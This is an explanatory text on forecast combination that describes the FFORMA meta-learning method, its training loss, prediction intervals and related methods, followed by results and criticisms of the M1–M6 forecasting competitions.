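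A user with a few important series can catch shared failures by plotting the members' forecasts together with the last two or three cycles of data. If the data have a clear yearly pattern and most of the forecasts are flat, the average also misses the seasonal pattern. The user should replace the flat members with models that include the season, or use the seasonal naive forecast. With thousands of series, the user can instead hold out the last cycle of each one and flag every series on which the average does worse than the seasonal naive forecast.

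## The M4 meta-learning method: weights learned from other series

An equal average includes models that fail on a given series, and one series rarely has enough past errors to estimate better weights. FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging) takes its weights from other series instead. A program records how nine forecasting methods performed on thousands of series and relates their errors to measurable features of each series, such as the strength of its trend. It then uses the features of a new series to set the weights. Forecasters call this meta-learning because the program learns about forecasting methods, not directly about future values. *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which came second in M4 and appeared in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition as M4-Meta.

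Talagala, Li and Kang (2019), in *FFORMPP*, review earlier attempts, going back to 1992, to choose forecasting methods using features of the series. One used 26 features to choose among three methods, and another used 127 to choose among four. Few consistently beat simple benchmarks. Talagala and colleagues give three possible reasons: poor features, an unsuitable learning algorithm, and training series that were not varied enough. M4 largely removed the last problem by supplying 100,000 series.

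### Building the training set

The M4 entry learned from the M4 series themselves. The program removes as many values from the end of each series as the forecast horizon and treats them as the future. It keeps at least two full seasonal cycles plus one observation, and never fewer than seven observations. The shortest monthly series has 42 observations, so the program keeps 25 and holds out 17 instead of the usual 18.

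It then fits nine methods to each shortened series. Montero-Manso (2018), in *Methodology*, lists them with the R commands, all from the same package as `auto.arima` and `ets`:

| Method | How it forecasts |
|---|---|
| Auto ARIMA | Full search over the model orders, without the usual approximation |
| ETS | Automatic choice of form |
| Theta | Half the trend line's slope added to simple smoothing |
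| TBATS | Exponential smoothing with sine and cosine waves for the season, an optional transformation of the data and ARMA errors |
| STL with autoregression | Removes the season, then forecasts the rest from its own past values |
| Neural network | One hidden layer, with past values of the series as inputs |
| Random walk | Last value |
| Random walk with drift | Last value plus the average past change |
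| Seasonal naive | Value one cycle earlier |

If a method cannot be fitted, for example because a series is constant, the seasonal naive forecast replaces it. A third of the pool is benchmark rules, so the program can fall back on them when the larger models add only estimation error.

The program compares each method's forecasts with the held-out values and records one error per method. This error is similar to OWA. It is the average of the method's sMAPE and MASE on that series, after each is divided by Naive2's average over all series. For M4 this produces a table with 100,000 rows, each containing the features of one shortened series and nine errors. The features must come from the shortened series alone, because a real forecaster would not have the held-out values.

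### The 42 features

A feature is a number that describes one property of a series. The 42 features in Montero-Manso's list fall into seven groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | 11 | Correlation between neighbouring values, in the series and in its changes |
| Trend, season and remainder | 9 | Strength of trend and season, curvature, position of the seasonal peak |
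| Shape and spread | 6 | Number of times the series crosses its median, length of flat stretches |
| Changing volatility | 5 | Correlation between neighbouring squared values |
| Fitted smoothing weights | 5 | $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from Holt's method, and all three weights from additive Holt–Winters |
| Stationarity and long memory | 3 | The KPSS statistic |
| Size | 3 | Length of the series, seasonal period |

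The strength of the trend uses the same formula as the seasonal strength in auto ARIMA, except that it compares the variance of the remainder with that of the seasonally adjusted series. If the adjusted series has a variance of 100 and the remainder has a variance of 4, the strength is 0.96. Drift, Holt's trend and similar methods tend to do well on such a series. Methods that forecast a flat line tend to do better when the strength is near zero.

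Features are unreliable on short series. The invented series 100, 104, 102, 108 rises overall, but the correlation between its neighbouring values is −0.26 because the values alternate around their mean of 103.5. A long series with a steady rise would have a correlation close to 1. Series length is also a feature, so the program can treat a correlation from 13 observations differently from one from 300.

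### From features to weights

FFORMA uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts the series by yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether the seasonal strength exceeds 0.6, and assigns the same number to every series in a final group. Boosting adds trees in sequence, each correcting the sum of the earlier ones. The M4 entry used the XGBoost library, which grows one tree per method in each round. Nine methods and 94 rounds gave 846 trees, and a series passes through at most 14 questions in each.

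For each series, the trees produce a score $y_i$ for every method $i$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{y_j}} .$$

With scores of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5, three methods would get weights of 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13. If $E_i$ is the recorded error of method $i$ on the series, the loss that training reduces is

$$L=\sum_i w_iE_i ,$$

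summed over all series. Montero-Manso explains that the weights can be read as probabilities, in which case the loss is the expected error of a forecaster who picks one method at random with those probabilities. He adds that positive weights with a fixed sum are less likely to overfit than unrestricted ones.

To reduce the loss, the algorithm needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each score rises:

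$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}=w_i\,(E_i-L).$$

Suppose three methods have errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 and start with equal weights. The loss is their mean, 1.033. The gradient for the first method is (0.8 − 1.033)/3 = −0.078, so raising its score lowers the loss. The table shows the effect of one round of boosting on a large group of series with these same errors, using the M4 entry's learning rate of 0.58:

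| Error | Weight before | Gradient | Change in score | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.333 | −0.078 | +0.22 | 0.403 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | −0.011 | +0.03 | 0.332 |
| 1.3 | 0.333 | +0.089 | −0.20 | 0.265 |

The loss falls from 1.033 to 0.999. XGBoost sets the size of each step by dividing the gradient of the loss by its curvature. The true curvature, $w_i(1-2w_i)(E_i-L)$, is negative for the first method, which is the best one, so dividing by it would lower that method's score. The FFORMA code therefore replaces it with a larger quantity that is never negative.

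The gradient depends on the differences between the methods' errors. If all nine methods have the same error on a series, every gradient is zero and the series has no influence on the trees, even if the error is large. A series on which one method does much worse than the others has a large influence. This makes sense because the choice of weights matters most when the methods' forecasts differ and some are badly wrong.

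### A loss that ignores cancellation

FFORMA's forecast is the weighted average of the methods' forecasts, but its loss is the weighted average of their errors. Opposite errors therefore partly cancel in the forecast but not in the loss. On the invented series, the equal average of drift and simple smoothing has a loss of 1.07 (with MASE as the error), but its forecast has a MASE of 0.54.

Training on this series would also move the weights in the wrong direction. Drift has the lower error, so each round raises its weight, and the loss is lowest when drift has all the weight. The forecast then has a MASE of 0.875, while the most accurate average gives drift a weight of only 0.36 and has a MASE of 0.50.

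The same is true of any group of similar series. The group's loss is a weighted average of the methods' mean errors, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the method with the lowest mean error. With enough rounds, training would therefore select a single method for each group. FFORMA still averages the methods because training starts from equal weights and stops after 94 rounds, well before that point.

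The decision about when to stop training takes into account that errors can cancel when forecasts are combined. The training script in *Reproducibility* (Montero-Manso, 2018) ranks settings by the OWA of the combined forecasts. It uses tenfold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the series and tests on the remaining tenth, with a different tenth held out each time. To guard against overfitting, the M4 entry used settings that restrained the trees more and scored nearly as well as the best ones.

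A loss based on the combined forecast would fit the purpose better, but it would require every method's forecasts during training and a more complicated gradient. Training the trees with FFORMA's loss requires only nine errors per series.

### Forecasting a new series

To forecast a new series, the program computes the 42 features from the series' full history, runs them through the trees, turns the scores into weights, fits all nine methods and averages their forecasts using those weights. It then replaces negative forecasts with zero, because the M4 data had no negative values. A user whose series can be negative, such as a trade balance, has to remove this step.

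Suppose the weights for the invented series were 0.60 for the random walk, 0.27 for drift and 0.13 for Theta. The three methods forecast 108, 110.7 and 106.2 for the first step, so the combination is 108.5. For the second step they forecast 108, 113.3 and 107.3, which gives 109.3. FFORMA uses the same weights at every horizon, so it cannot use a flexible model for next month and a cautious one for 18 months ahead, although the best method often changes with the horizon.

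The weights depend only on the features, so the program can compute them before fitting any of the methods. A user with many series can save time by skipping methods with tiny weights and rescaling the remaining weights. For example, leaving out a method with a 2% weight whose forecast is 10% away from the others changes the combined forecast by about 0.2%.

### Prediction intervals

Two published accounts of FFORMA's M4 intervals conflict. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations*, write that the entry averaged the 95% limits from the random walk, seasonal naive and Theta methods with equal weights. Montero-Manso's own account gives the same three methods but different weights and a different centre for the intervals.

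In his account, the interval is centred on FFORMA's combined forecast $c$. The program takes the half-width $r_i$ of each method's 95% interval and forms

$$c\;\pm\;\sum_{i=1}^{3}v_i\,r_i .$$

The method chooses the weights $v_i$ that minimise the mean scaled interval score on the training set. The weights need not sum to one, so they can widen the intervals if the originals are too narrow, as automatic intervals usually are. Each step ahead, from 1 to 48, has its own set of weights, which applies to all series.

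Montero-Manso's sample output supports the view that the interval weights are fitted rather than equal. For one daily M4 series, the half-width of the interval falls from 1,262 at step 6 to 1,063 at step 7. An equal average could not shrink, because the intervals of all three methods either stay the same or widen with the horizon. The drop probably comes from the yearly series, which make up 23% of M4 and, with a horizon of six, affect only the weights for steps 1 to 6. A daily series thus gets wider intervals for its first six days partly because of errors on yearly data. The weights for steps 19 to 48 depend only on the 414 hourly series.

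A user who retrains the intervals should fit separate weights for each frequency and check that the widths never fall as the horizon grows. The intervals are centred on the trees' forecasts. If the trees were trained on the held-out values of a series, their forecasts for it are too accurate, and the fitted intervals will be too narrow for new data. Montero-Manso describes avoiding this by using trees trained on other series, but the short training script he published does not do so.

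Wang and colleagues use the features of a series to decide how to combine the methods' prediction intervals. For each method, they fit a smooth regression that predicts its interval score from those features. They then drop the methods with poor predicted scores and weight the rest. On the yearly, quarterly and monthly M4 series, this selective combination did significantly better than a weighted combination of all the methods. It also compared well with the leading M4 entrants, although Wang and colleagues caution that they had access to the test data and the entrants did not.

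### FFORMS, FFORMPP and DONUT

FFORMA belongs to a family of methods that differ in what the program predicts from the features:

| Method | Prediction | Learning algorithm | Methods fitted to a new series |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMS | The best single method | Random forest | 1 |
| FFORMA | A weight for each method | Gradient-boosted trees | 9 |
| FFORMPP | The error of each method | Bayesian regression | The few with the lowest predicted errors |
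| DONUT | A weight for each method | Neural network | 14 |

FFORMS (feature-based forecast model selection) preceded FFORMA. It labels each training series with the method that had the lowest error and trains a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict the label. It is fast to use because only the chosen method has to be fitted. However, the labels don't record the size of the errors. If three methods have errors of 0.80, 0.81 and 5.00, choosing the second is almost as good as choosing the first and choosing the third is far worse, but both count as one wrong label. FFORMA's loss penalizes the third choice much more than the second.

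In FFORMPP (feature-based forecast model performance prediction), Talagala and colleagues fit a single regression that predicts the size of every method's error, measured by MASE. The regression predicts these errors jointly, which allows for methods often failing on the same series. The program then ranks the methods by predicted error and fits only the best one or several. Talagala and colleagues report accuracy comparable to other ways of selecting and combining models, with less computation. A predicted error is also easier to interpret than a weight, since a user can see whether every method is predicted to do badly.

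In *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, Ankile and Krange (2022) propose DONUT, short for "do not utilize human beliefs", to remove the choices that people made in FFORMA. They train a neural network to compress each series into 32 numbers from which it can reconstruct the series, and use those numbers as additional features. A second network turns them and the 42 hand-made features into weights for FFORMA's nine methods and five others, including a mean-reverting model and two regressions that forecast extreme quantiles. The training loss for this second network is the OWA, calculated against the actual values.

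Ankile and Krange report that DONUT significantly outperformed FFORMA on the M4 data. The learned features were slightly more useful than the hand-made ones, and using both was best. But DONUT also differs from FFORMA in its pool of forecasting methods and its weighting algorithm, and Ankile and Krange attribute part of the gain to the larger pool. The result therefore does not show that the hand-made features are FFORMA's main weakness.

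They also calculated how accurate FFORMA's nine methods could have been with the future values known in advance. Choosing the best method for each series would have given a MASE of 1.053, and choosing the best weights would have given 0.944, about 10% lower. A single method was the best possible combination on only 34% of the series. These two MASEs are 32% and 39% below FFORMA's actual MASE, but most of that gap probably can't be closed. A yearly series has only six values to forecast, and nine methods allow eight free weights, so the best weights in hindsight largely fit the noise in those six values.

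### Replications and the erratum

The Python package *fforma-1* is an independent implementation with published scores on the M4 data. Its documentation gives OWA results for the features from the original R code and for the package's own version of the features:

| Frequency | M4 entry | Python, original features | Python, own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.818 |
| Quarterly | 0.847 | 0.849 | 0.857 |
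| Monthly | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.877 |
| Weekly | 0.914 for weekly, daily and hourly together | 0.887 | 0.884 |
| Daily | | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Hourly | | 0.510 | 0.489 |

The documentation gives 0.914 for weekly, daily and hourly data alike, almost certainly because it is one score for the three combined. The average of the three Python scores, weighted by the number of series, is about 0.93, so the replication is close there too.

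With the original features, the Python version is within 0.4% of the M4 entry on yearly, quarterly and monthly data. With its own features it is 1% to 2% worse, so small differences in how a program calculates the features reduce accuracy more than rewriting the rest of the method does. Rerunning the original R code also changes the forecasts, because its neural network starts from random values, but Montero-Manso expects differences of less than 0.1%.

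The meta-learning method's error is about half of Naive2's on hourly data but only 2% lower than Naive2's on daily data. Learned weights can do little for a series if no method in the pool forecasts it much better than a random walk.

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published an erratum to the paper by Montero-Manso and colleagues in 2021 (volume 37, pages 1310–1311). Anyone working from the paper should also read the erratum.

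### When to use it

FFORMA needs a large collection of training series, which Wang and colleagues assume come from the same population as the series to be forecast. The M4 entry met this condition almost perfectly because it trained on shortened versions of the series it had to forecast. A retailer with 20,000 products can do the same, but an analyst with 12 exchange rates has too few series and must use weights learned from a different collection.

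The simplest collection to borrow is M4, because the trees trained on it are published in a package of about one gigabyte. The training series were mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly, so there is little reason to trust the trees on data such as daily counts of border incidents, which contain many zeros. A user can compare the features of the new series with those of the training series. Trees cannot extrapolate, so a series with a feature beyond the training range gets the same treatment as the most extreme training series.

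Simulated series can fill gaps in a training collection. Talagala and colleagues trained FFORMPP on the series from the first M competition and M3, plus 10,000 simulated series for each frequency. For weekly, daily and hourly data, they had only simulated series. They warn that training on simulations alone can be dangerous because the simulated series may not represent the real ones.

The held-out period also affects the learned weights. M4 had no dates, but in most practical collections all series end in the same month. If the held-out months were a recession, the trees learn which methods did well in a recession, and during the recovery they will give more weight to flat forecasts than to trending ones. Repeating the hold-out at several earlier dates gives the trees a more varied sample, but requires fitting every method again for each date.

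Computing time is the second obstacle. Training requires fitting all nine methods to every shortened series, and forecasting requires fitting them again to the full series. At the speed Ebrahim and El-Kotory measured, stepwise auto ARIMA alone would need about 133 hours on one processor core to fit 100,000 seasonal series twice, and the full search that FFORMA uses is slower. The time is manageable for a few thousand series, and the work is easy to divide among cores.

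The M4 entry's R package, *M4metalearning* by Montero-Manso, Talagala and colleagues, requires modified versions of both XGBoost and the program that computes the features. A later R package, *FFORMA*, is easier to use and lets the user replace the pool of methods or select a single method instead of averaging. Its documentation recommends it for new forecasts, but it no longer reproduces the M4 results exactly. It also needs the modified XGBoost, which is overwritten if the user installs the standard version. Its introductory example trains on only 30 series, which is enough to show the commands but far too few to learn weights from 42 features.

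There is good evidence that learned weights are worth the effort for large collections, but it depends on the alternative. According to Ankile and Krange, FFORMA's OWA on M4 was 14% lower than that of an equal average of its nine methods. That average is a weak comparison, however, because the pool includes three benchmark rules that nobody would weight equally with ETS on a strongly seasonal series with a trend. Van der Slot's (2021) thesis on daily, hourly and 15-minute data, *Forecast combination in high frequency data*, found that the two best combinations were FFORMA and weighting by past accuracy, which requires no other series.

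A user with a suitable collection can test FFORMA by setting aside the most recent cycle of every series before training. The user then trains the trees on an earlier hold-out and compares FFORMA's forecasts for the cycle set aside with those from an equal average of auto ARIMA, ETS and Theta. If FFORMA's error is not clearly lower, the equal average is the better choice because it takes far less computing and needs no retraining when the data change.

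## Results in the M competitions

In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published a comparison of forecasting methods on 111 real series. Simple rules were at least as accurate as ARIMA models that experts had built by hand with the Box–Jenkins procedure, which most statisticians then preferred. Forty years later, Makridakis and colleagues reported that the average percentage error was 1.4% lower for Naive2 and 2.61% lower for simple exponential smoothing than for the ARIMA models. (These are probably percentage points, like the M3 gaps in the same passage.) Many statisticians rejected the 1979 result, and Makridakis responded with open competitions in which anyone could enter their preferred method.

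### M1 to M3

M1 (1982) had 1,001 series and M2 (1993) had 29, and their findings were similar. Unusually, M2's organisers did not disguise the series, and forecasters could look up whatever they wanted and use their judgement. M2 is also the competition that researchers have used least. Nikolopoulos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *On the M4.0 forecasting competition*, count 288 citations for M2 and 1,360 for M1.

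Theta's winning sMAPE in M3 (2000) was 2.46 percentage points below that of Naive2, 1.31 below simple smoothing and 1.00 below an automatic Box–Jenkins program. Hyndman later recalculated the errors of several M3 entries from their original forecasts and added ETS, auto ARIMA and the equal average of the two:

| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Theta (M3 entry) | 12.76 | 1.39 |
| Average of ETS and auto ARIMA | 12.77 | 1.40 |
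| ForecastPro (M3 entry, commercial) | 13.06 | 1.47 |
| ETS | 13.07 | 1.43 |
| ForecastX (M3 entry, commercial) | 13.09 | 1.42 |
| Auto ARIMA | 13.57 | 1.45 |
| Automatic Box–Jenkins (M3 entry) | 13.72 | 1.54 |

The recalculated sMAPEs are usually a little lower than the published ones (Theta's was 13.01), and Hyndman does not know why. The average of ETS and auto ARIMA practically ties with Theta, but Hyndman ran it years after the outcomes were public, so it is not equivalent to a blind entry. Auto ARIMA is only slightly better than the Box–Jenkins program of 2000, clearly worse than ETS on sMAPE, and almost level with ETS on MASE.

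### The design of M4

M4 had 33 times as many series as M3. They came from six fields, which Cawood and van Zyl (2022), in *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, list by frequency:

| Field | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 6,538 | 6,020 | 10,975 | 112 | 1,476 | 0 | 25,121 |
| Finance | 6,519 | 5,305 | 10,987 | 164 | 1,559 | 0 | 24,534 |
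| Macro | 3,903 | 5,315 | 10,016 | 41 | 127 | 0 | 19,402 |
| Industry | 3,716 | 4,637 | 10,017 | 6 | 422 | 0 | 18,798 |
| Demographic | 1,088 | 1,858 | 5,728 | 24 | 10 | 0 | 8,708 |
| Other | 1,236 | 865 | 277 | 12 | 633 | 414 | 3,437 |

The M4 organisers offered €27,000 in prizes and released the actual values on 4 July 2018, five weeks after the deadline. According to the University of Nicosia, 248 individuals and teams from 48 countries took part, and 50 of them completed forecasts for all 100,000 series.

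The organisers also ran several methods for comparison, including the naive rules, Comb and its three members, Theta, automatic ETS, auto ARIMA and two basic neural networks. They reproduced almost half of the submitted methods, including the top nine, and put the code online with the data. M4 is therefore much easier to check than a typical published comparison, where the researchers who propose a method also choose the test.

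### Overall scores

These are the scores in *The M4 Competition* over all 100,000 series. The first three methods were entries, and the organisers ran the others themselves.

| Method | Place | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid | 1 | 11.37 | 1.536 | 0.821 |
| FFORMA | 2 | 11.72 | 1.551 | 0.838 |
| SCUM | 6 | 11.89 | 1.565 | 0.848 |
| Theta | – | 12.31 | 1.696 | 0.897 |
| Comb | – | 12.56 | 1.663 | 0.898 |
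| Auto ARIMA | – | 12.66 | 1.666 | 0.903 |
| ETS | – | 12.73 | 1.680 | 0.908 |
| Naive2 | – | 13.56 | 1.912 | 1.000 |

The M4 winner's overall weighted average (OWA) of errors is 17.9% below that of Naive2. Theta achieves 58% of that reduction, and SCUM, the median of four standard models, achieves 85%. The four classical benchmarks have OWAs within about 1% of each other.

Makridakis and colleagues report that the M4 winner's sMAPE was 9.4% better than Comb's and 19.3% better than Naive2's. The first figure is a share of Comb's error, but the second is a share of the winner's own error. As a share of Naive2's error, the improvement is 16.1%. They also contrast the 19.3% with the 1.4% by which the ARIMA models lost in 1979, although the older figure is probably in percentage points.

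Sixteen methods beat Comb, and Makridakis and colleagues conclude that M4 ended a 40-year "forecasting winter" in which complexity had not improved accuracy. They also report the forecaster Michael Gilliland's view that it is time for the death knell of ARIMA models. The scores support the conclusion about complexity better than the view about ARIMA. Auto ARIMA lost to Theta but beat ETS, and both FFORMA and SCUM include it. Nikolopoulos and colleagues, quoting the football manager José Mourinho on the need for good eggs to make a good omelette, ask who deserves the credit when a combination wins.

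A single simple method can also do much better than the benchmarks. After the competition, Castle and colleagues tested THIMA.log, a simplified Theta method. It takes the logarithm of nearly every series, projects half of the average past change forward, and adds a correction from one moving-average coefficient. Its OWA was 0.865, the same as their much more elaborate entry. They designed it with the M4 outcomes available, so the score is somewhat optimistic, but the method estimates very few parameters and also beat standard Theta on M3.

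### Smyl's hybrid

Slawek Smyl, then a data scientist at Uber, won with a method that smooths each series separately but learns the trend from all of them. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, starts from multiplicative Holt–Winters and removes its slope. For data with one seasonal cycle of $m$ observations, this leaves

$$\ell_t=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1},\qquad s_{t+m}=\gamma\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t}+(1-\gamma)\,s_t .$$

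A neural network supplies the trend. Its input is a window of recent values, each divided by the latest level and by its own seasonal effect, and then converted to a logarithm. If the level is 200, a value of 180 from a month with a seasonal effect of 0.9 becomes log(180/180) = 0. A value of 209 from a month with an effect of 1.1 becomes log(209/220) = −0.05. The network returns one number $g_h$ for each step ahead, and the forecast is

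$$\hat y_{T+h}=\ell_T\,s_{T+h}\,e^{g_h}.$$

With a level of 200, a seasonal effect of 1.2 and $g_h=0.05$, the forecast is 252.

Dividing by the level lets the network learn from a shop that sells 200 units and one that sells 2 million as if they were the same size. Smyl rejected the common alternative of scaling each series to the range from 0 to 1, because a series that grows from 100 to 110 would then look the same as one that grows from 100 to 200, and the network could not distinguish a weak trend from a strong one.

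Each series has its own smoothing weights and starting seasonal effects, while all series of the same frequency typically share the network's weights. The program fits both sets in one optimisation, adjusting the seasonal effects to improve the final forecasts, whereas Naive2 and Theta remove the season beforehand. The network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it. For hourly data, Smyl used two seasonal cycles, of 24 and 168 hours.

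In tests on held-out data, the forecasts were too high on average, probably because the network worked with logarithms. Smyl corrected this by making the training penalty slightly larger for forecasts that were too high. The winning method is itself a combination, since its final forecast averages the output of several training runs and of the last stages of each run.

### Results by frequency

Cawood and van Zyl calculated the OWA of the original M4 forecasts separately for each frequency:

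| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.864 | 1.046 | 0.440 |
| Auto ARIMA | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.925 | 1.047 | 0.577 |
| Theta | 0.872 | 0.917 | 0.907 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 1.006 |
| Comb | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.920 | 0.944 | 0.981 | 1.556 |
| Damped trend | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.141 |

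Comb leads the classical methods on yearly and quarterly data, and auto ARIMA leads them on monthly, weekly and hourly data. Among the three largest groups, Smyl's method has its biggest lead on yearly data, which has no seasonality and where accuracy depends almost entirely on the trend. SCUM's members also differ most in accuracy on yearly data. Petropoulos and Svetunkov report that yearly sMAPE was 12.3% higher for ETS than for SCUM, 11.0% higher for auto ARIMA and only 0.1% higher for the dynamic optimised Theta model.

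Smyl's overall lead over FFORMA comes from yearly and monthly data, which make up 71% of the series. The two methods had the same OWA on quarterly data. FFORMA was more accurate on weekly data (a MASE of 2.11 against Smyl's 2.36), daily data (3.34 against 3.45) and hourly data (0.81 against 0.89), according to Talagala and colleagues. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for hourly data.

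On daily data, the winner was 4.6% worse than Naive2, and the best benchmark, Comb, was only 1.9% better. *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) compares five other runs on the same data, and their sMAPEs all fall between 3.01% and 3.13%. Castle and colleagues find the random walk very hard to beat on these series, as they would expect for largely financial data. Only 37% of the daily series come from finance, but nearly all the series wander in the same way. For a daily price or exchange rate, the random walk is a sensible default, and a more complicated model is worth using only if it forecasts better on held-out data.

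On the hourly data, Smyl's method had less than half the error of Naive2, and auto ARIMA had 42% less. Comb had 56% more, probably because it includes Holt's method, which extends a straight-line trend over all 48 forecast steps. Many hourly series have a weekly cycle as well as a daily one, and Naive2, Theta and Comb adjust for only the daily one. The entry by Castle and colleagues, which models both cycles, had an hourly MASE of 0.80, compared with 2.50 for THIMA.log, which does not model both.

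A method can also do well on most hourly series and fail badly on a few. In the Monash comparison, TBATS, which can model several cycles, had a median sMAPE of 6.6% but a mean of 28.1%. A single regression fitted to all the series together had a median of 5.8% and a mean of 11.7%. Someone running TBATS unattended would need a check to catch such failures.

### Prediction intervals

M4's interval scores spread much further apart than its point scores. *The M4 Competition* gives these values of MSIS, where lower is better:

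| Method | Place | MSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid | 1 | 12.23 |
| FFORMA | 2 | 14.33 |
| Castle and colleagues' entry | 3 | 15.18 |
| ETS (organisers' run) | 4 | 15.68 |
| SCUM | 6 | 15.98 |
| Auto ARIMA (organisers' run) | 9 | 18.68 |

The coverage of Smyl's 95% intervals was within 0.2 percentage points of the target, and FFORMA's was within 1 point. Makridakis and colleagues know of no earlier method that estimated uncertainty so precisely. Unlike ETS and auto ARIMA, both methods learned interval widths from past forecast errors. Smyl trained separate networks to output the lower and upper limits directly, and FFORMA fitted the widths to errors on other series.

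ETS placed fourth on prediction intervals, far ahead of auto ARIMA, although its point forecasts were slightly worse. *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019) also reports this ranking. The result makes ETS a strong choice for a user who needs a range and has only one series.

Castle and colleagues came third with intervals they had built to contain 90% of outcomes, although M4 scored them as 95% intervals. After the competition, they rebuilt the intervals with an allowance for short histories and a widening factor tuned on held-out data, which lowered the MSIS to 13.10. This score is therefore not a blind result.

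### Pure machine learning and computing cost

Six entries used only machine learning. None was more accurate than Comb and only one beat Naive2, according to the University of Nicosia. Smyl argues that a machine learning model needs to be trained on many series, because a single short series has too little data to learn from.

The machine-learning methods did poorly partly because of how they were implemented. *Forecasting with sktime* reran the organisers' methods in new software and found no difference for the naive rules, small differences for the statistical methods and large improvements for the machine-learning ones. On the hourly data, simple machine-learning models beat the statistical methods and came close to the best M4 entries. Each hourly series has at least 700 observations, which gives a model much more training data than a yearly series with 13.

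Computing costs differ far more than accuracy. Nikolopoulos and colleagues give the time to forecast all 100,000 series on eight processor cores:

| Method | Minutes | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.7 | 0.897 |
| ETS | 888 | 0.908 |
| Auto ARIMA | 3,030 | 0.903 |

A large retailer may have only a few hours each night to forecast 100,000 to 150,000 products. Theta can easily finish in that time, but on the same machine ETS would need 15 hours and auto ARIMA more than two days. More cores would solve the problem but cost more money. Choosing a method can cost even more. One M4 participant told the organisers about a huge electricity bill after running five home computers almost constantly for four and a half months.

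### M5 and the Kaggle retail competitions

Entrants in M5 (2020) forecast 28 days of unit sales at Walmart. Of the 42,840 series, 30,490 each covered one product in one store. The rest were totals, up to the whole company, so the series were related. Most of the product series were intermittent, with many days of no sales. Entrants also had data on prices, promotions and calendar events. The organisers scored forecasts with a weighted version of RMSSE, the squared-error counterpart of MASE, so all-zero forecasts had no artificial advantage.

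The best benchmark in M5 was automatic exponential smoothing, which chose a model for each product in each store and added up the forecasts to get the totals. *M5 accuracy competition* (2020) reports that 415 of 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat it. More than half of the teams did worse than the naive forecast. The winner's error was 22.4% lower than the smoothing benchmark's, a far larger lead than Smyl had over the M4 benchmarks.

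The winning team averaged forecasts from several sets of gradient-boosted trees, each trained on many series at once, and most of the other leading entries used similar trees. The trees outperformed smoothing because they learned from thousands of products together and used prices and events that the smoothing models did not use, but the competition results cannot separate these two effects.

Kaggle, the website that hosted M5, had run several retail competitions before it. In 2014, the winner of a contest to forecast weekly sales by department at Walmart averaged mostly ETS and ARIMA forecasts, and used related series only to clean the data, by smoothing each department's sales across stores. In 2015, boosted trees trained across stores won a contest to forecast daily sales at Rossmann, a German drugstore chain. In 2018, a mixture of boosted trees and neural networks won one for Corporación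 Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocer.

### M6

M6 ran from 2022 to 2023 on 100 financial assets, half American shares and half exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks, entrants gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the group. The benchmark assigned every fifth a probability of 20%. Fewer than a quarter of the 163 teams beat it over the whole year, and the best team's score was only about 2% better. The result is consistent with M4's daily data, and it suggests that forecasters in question tournaments may also struggle to beat a simple benchmark on questions about prices.

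### Criticisms of M4

Nikolopoulos and colleagues argue that blind, one-off competitions on anonymous series no longer serve their purpose. They would prefer fewer, named series, with participants submitting forecasts every two or three months. Brundage (2019), in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, calls M4 a huge success but says it differs from the forecasting problems practitioners face. The organisers could reply that anonymity makes M4 a fair test of automatic methods. M6 later closely matched the proposal by Nikolopoulos and colleagues, using named assets and monthly forecasts.

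The missing dates cause a more technical problem. M4 series end at different times, as Castle and colleagues point out, so a method that trains on the whole collection can inadvertently use future information. If one series ends in 2008 and another runs to 2012, a network trained on both has data from after the financial crisis when it forecasts the first. Smyl's method and FFORMA could both have benefited from this, but ETS and auto ARIMA could not. One possible sign of it in Talagala and colleagues' scores is the third-placed entry's MASE of 2.64 on daily data, 21% below FFORMA's. That is a large lead on series that hardly any method can forecast, but the scores alone are not enough to identify its cause. M5 is the best evidence that learning across series works without such leaks, because all its series end on the same day.

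M4 also left out intermittent demand, such as demand for spare parts. Nikolopoulos and colleagues say spare parts make up 60% of any inventory, and they call the omission a sin of commission after 40 years of competitions without such series. M4's rankings are therefore of little use for slow-selling products, and M5, which included such series, is the better guide.

The ranking also depends on how the organisers average the errors. Cawood and van Zyl cite Egrioglu and Fildes, who argue that the median OWA is fairer because a few very large errors distort the mean. On yearly data, Theta beats the damped trend and auto ARIMA on the mean but loses to both on the median, which suggests that its advantage comes from avoiding very bad forecasts. That matters to a business that loses a lot of money when errors are large. Smyl's method beats the four benchmarks on both measures for yearly, quarterly,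 monthly and weekly data, so the choice of average does not explain its win.

Another reanalysis, *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), treats a method's gains on the monthly M4 series like investment returns and divides the average gain by the variability of those gains. Auto ARIMA scores higher than ETS on MASE (0.09 against 0.07) but lower on OWA (0.14 against 0.19).

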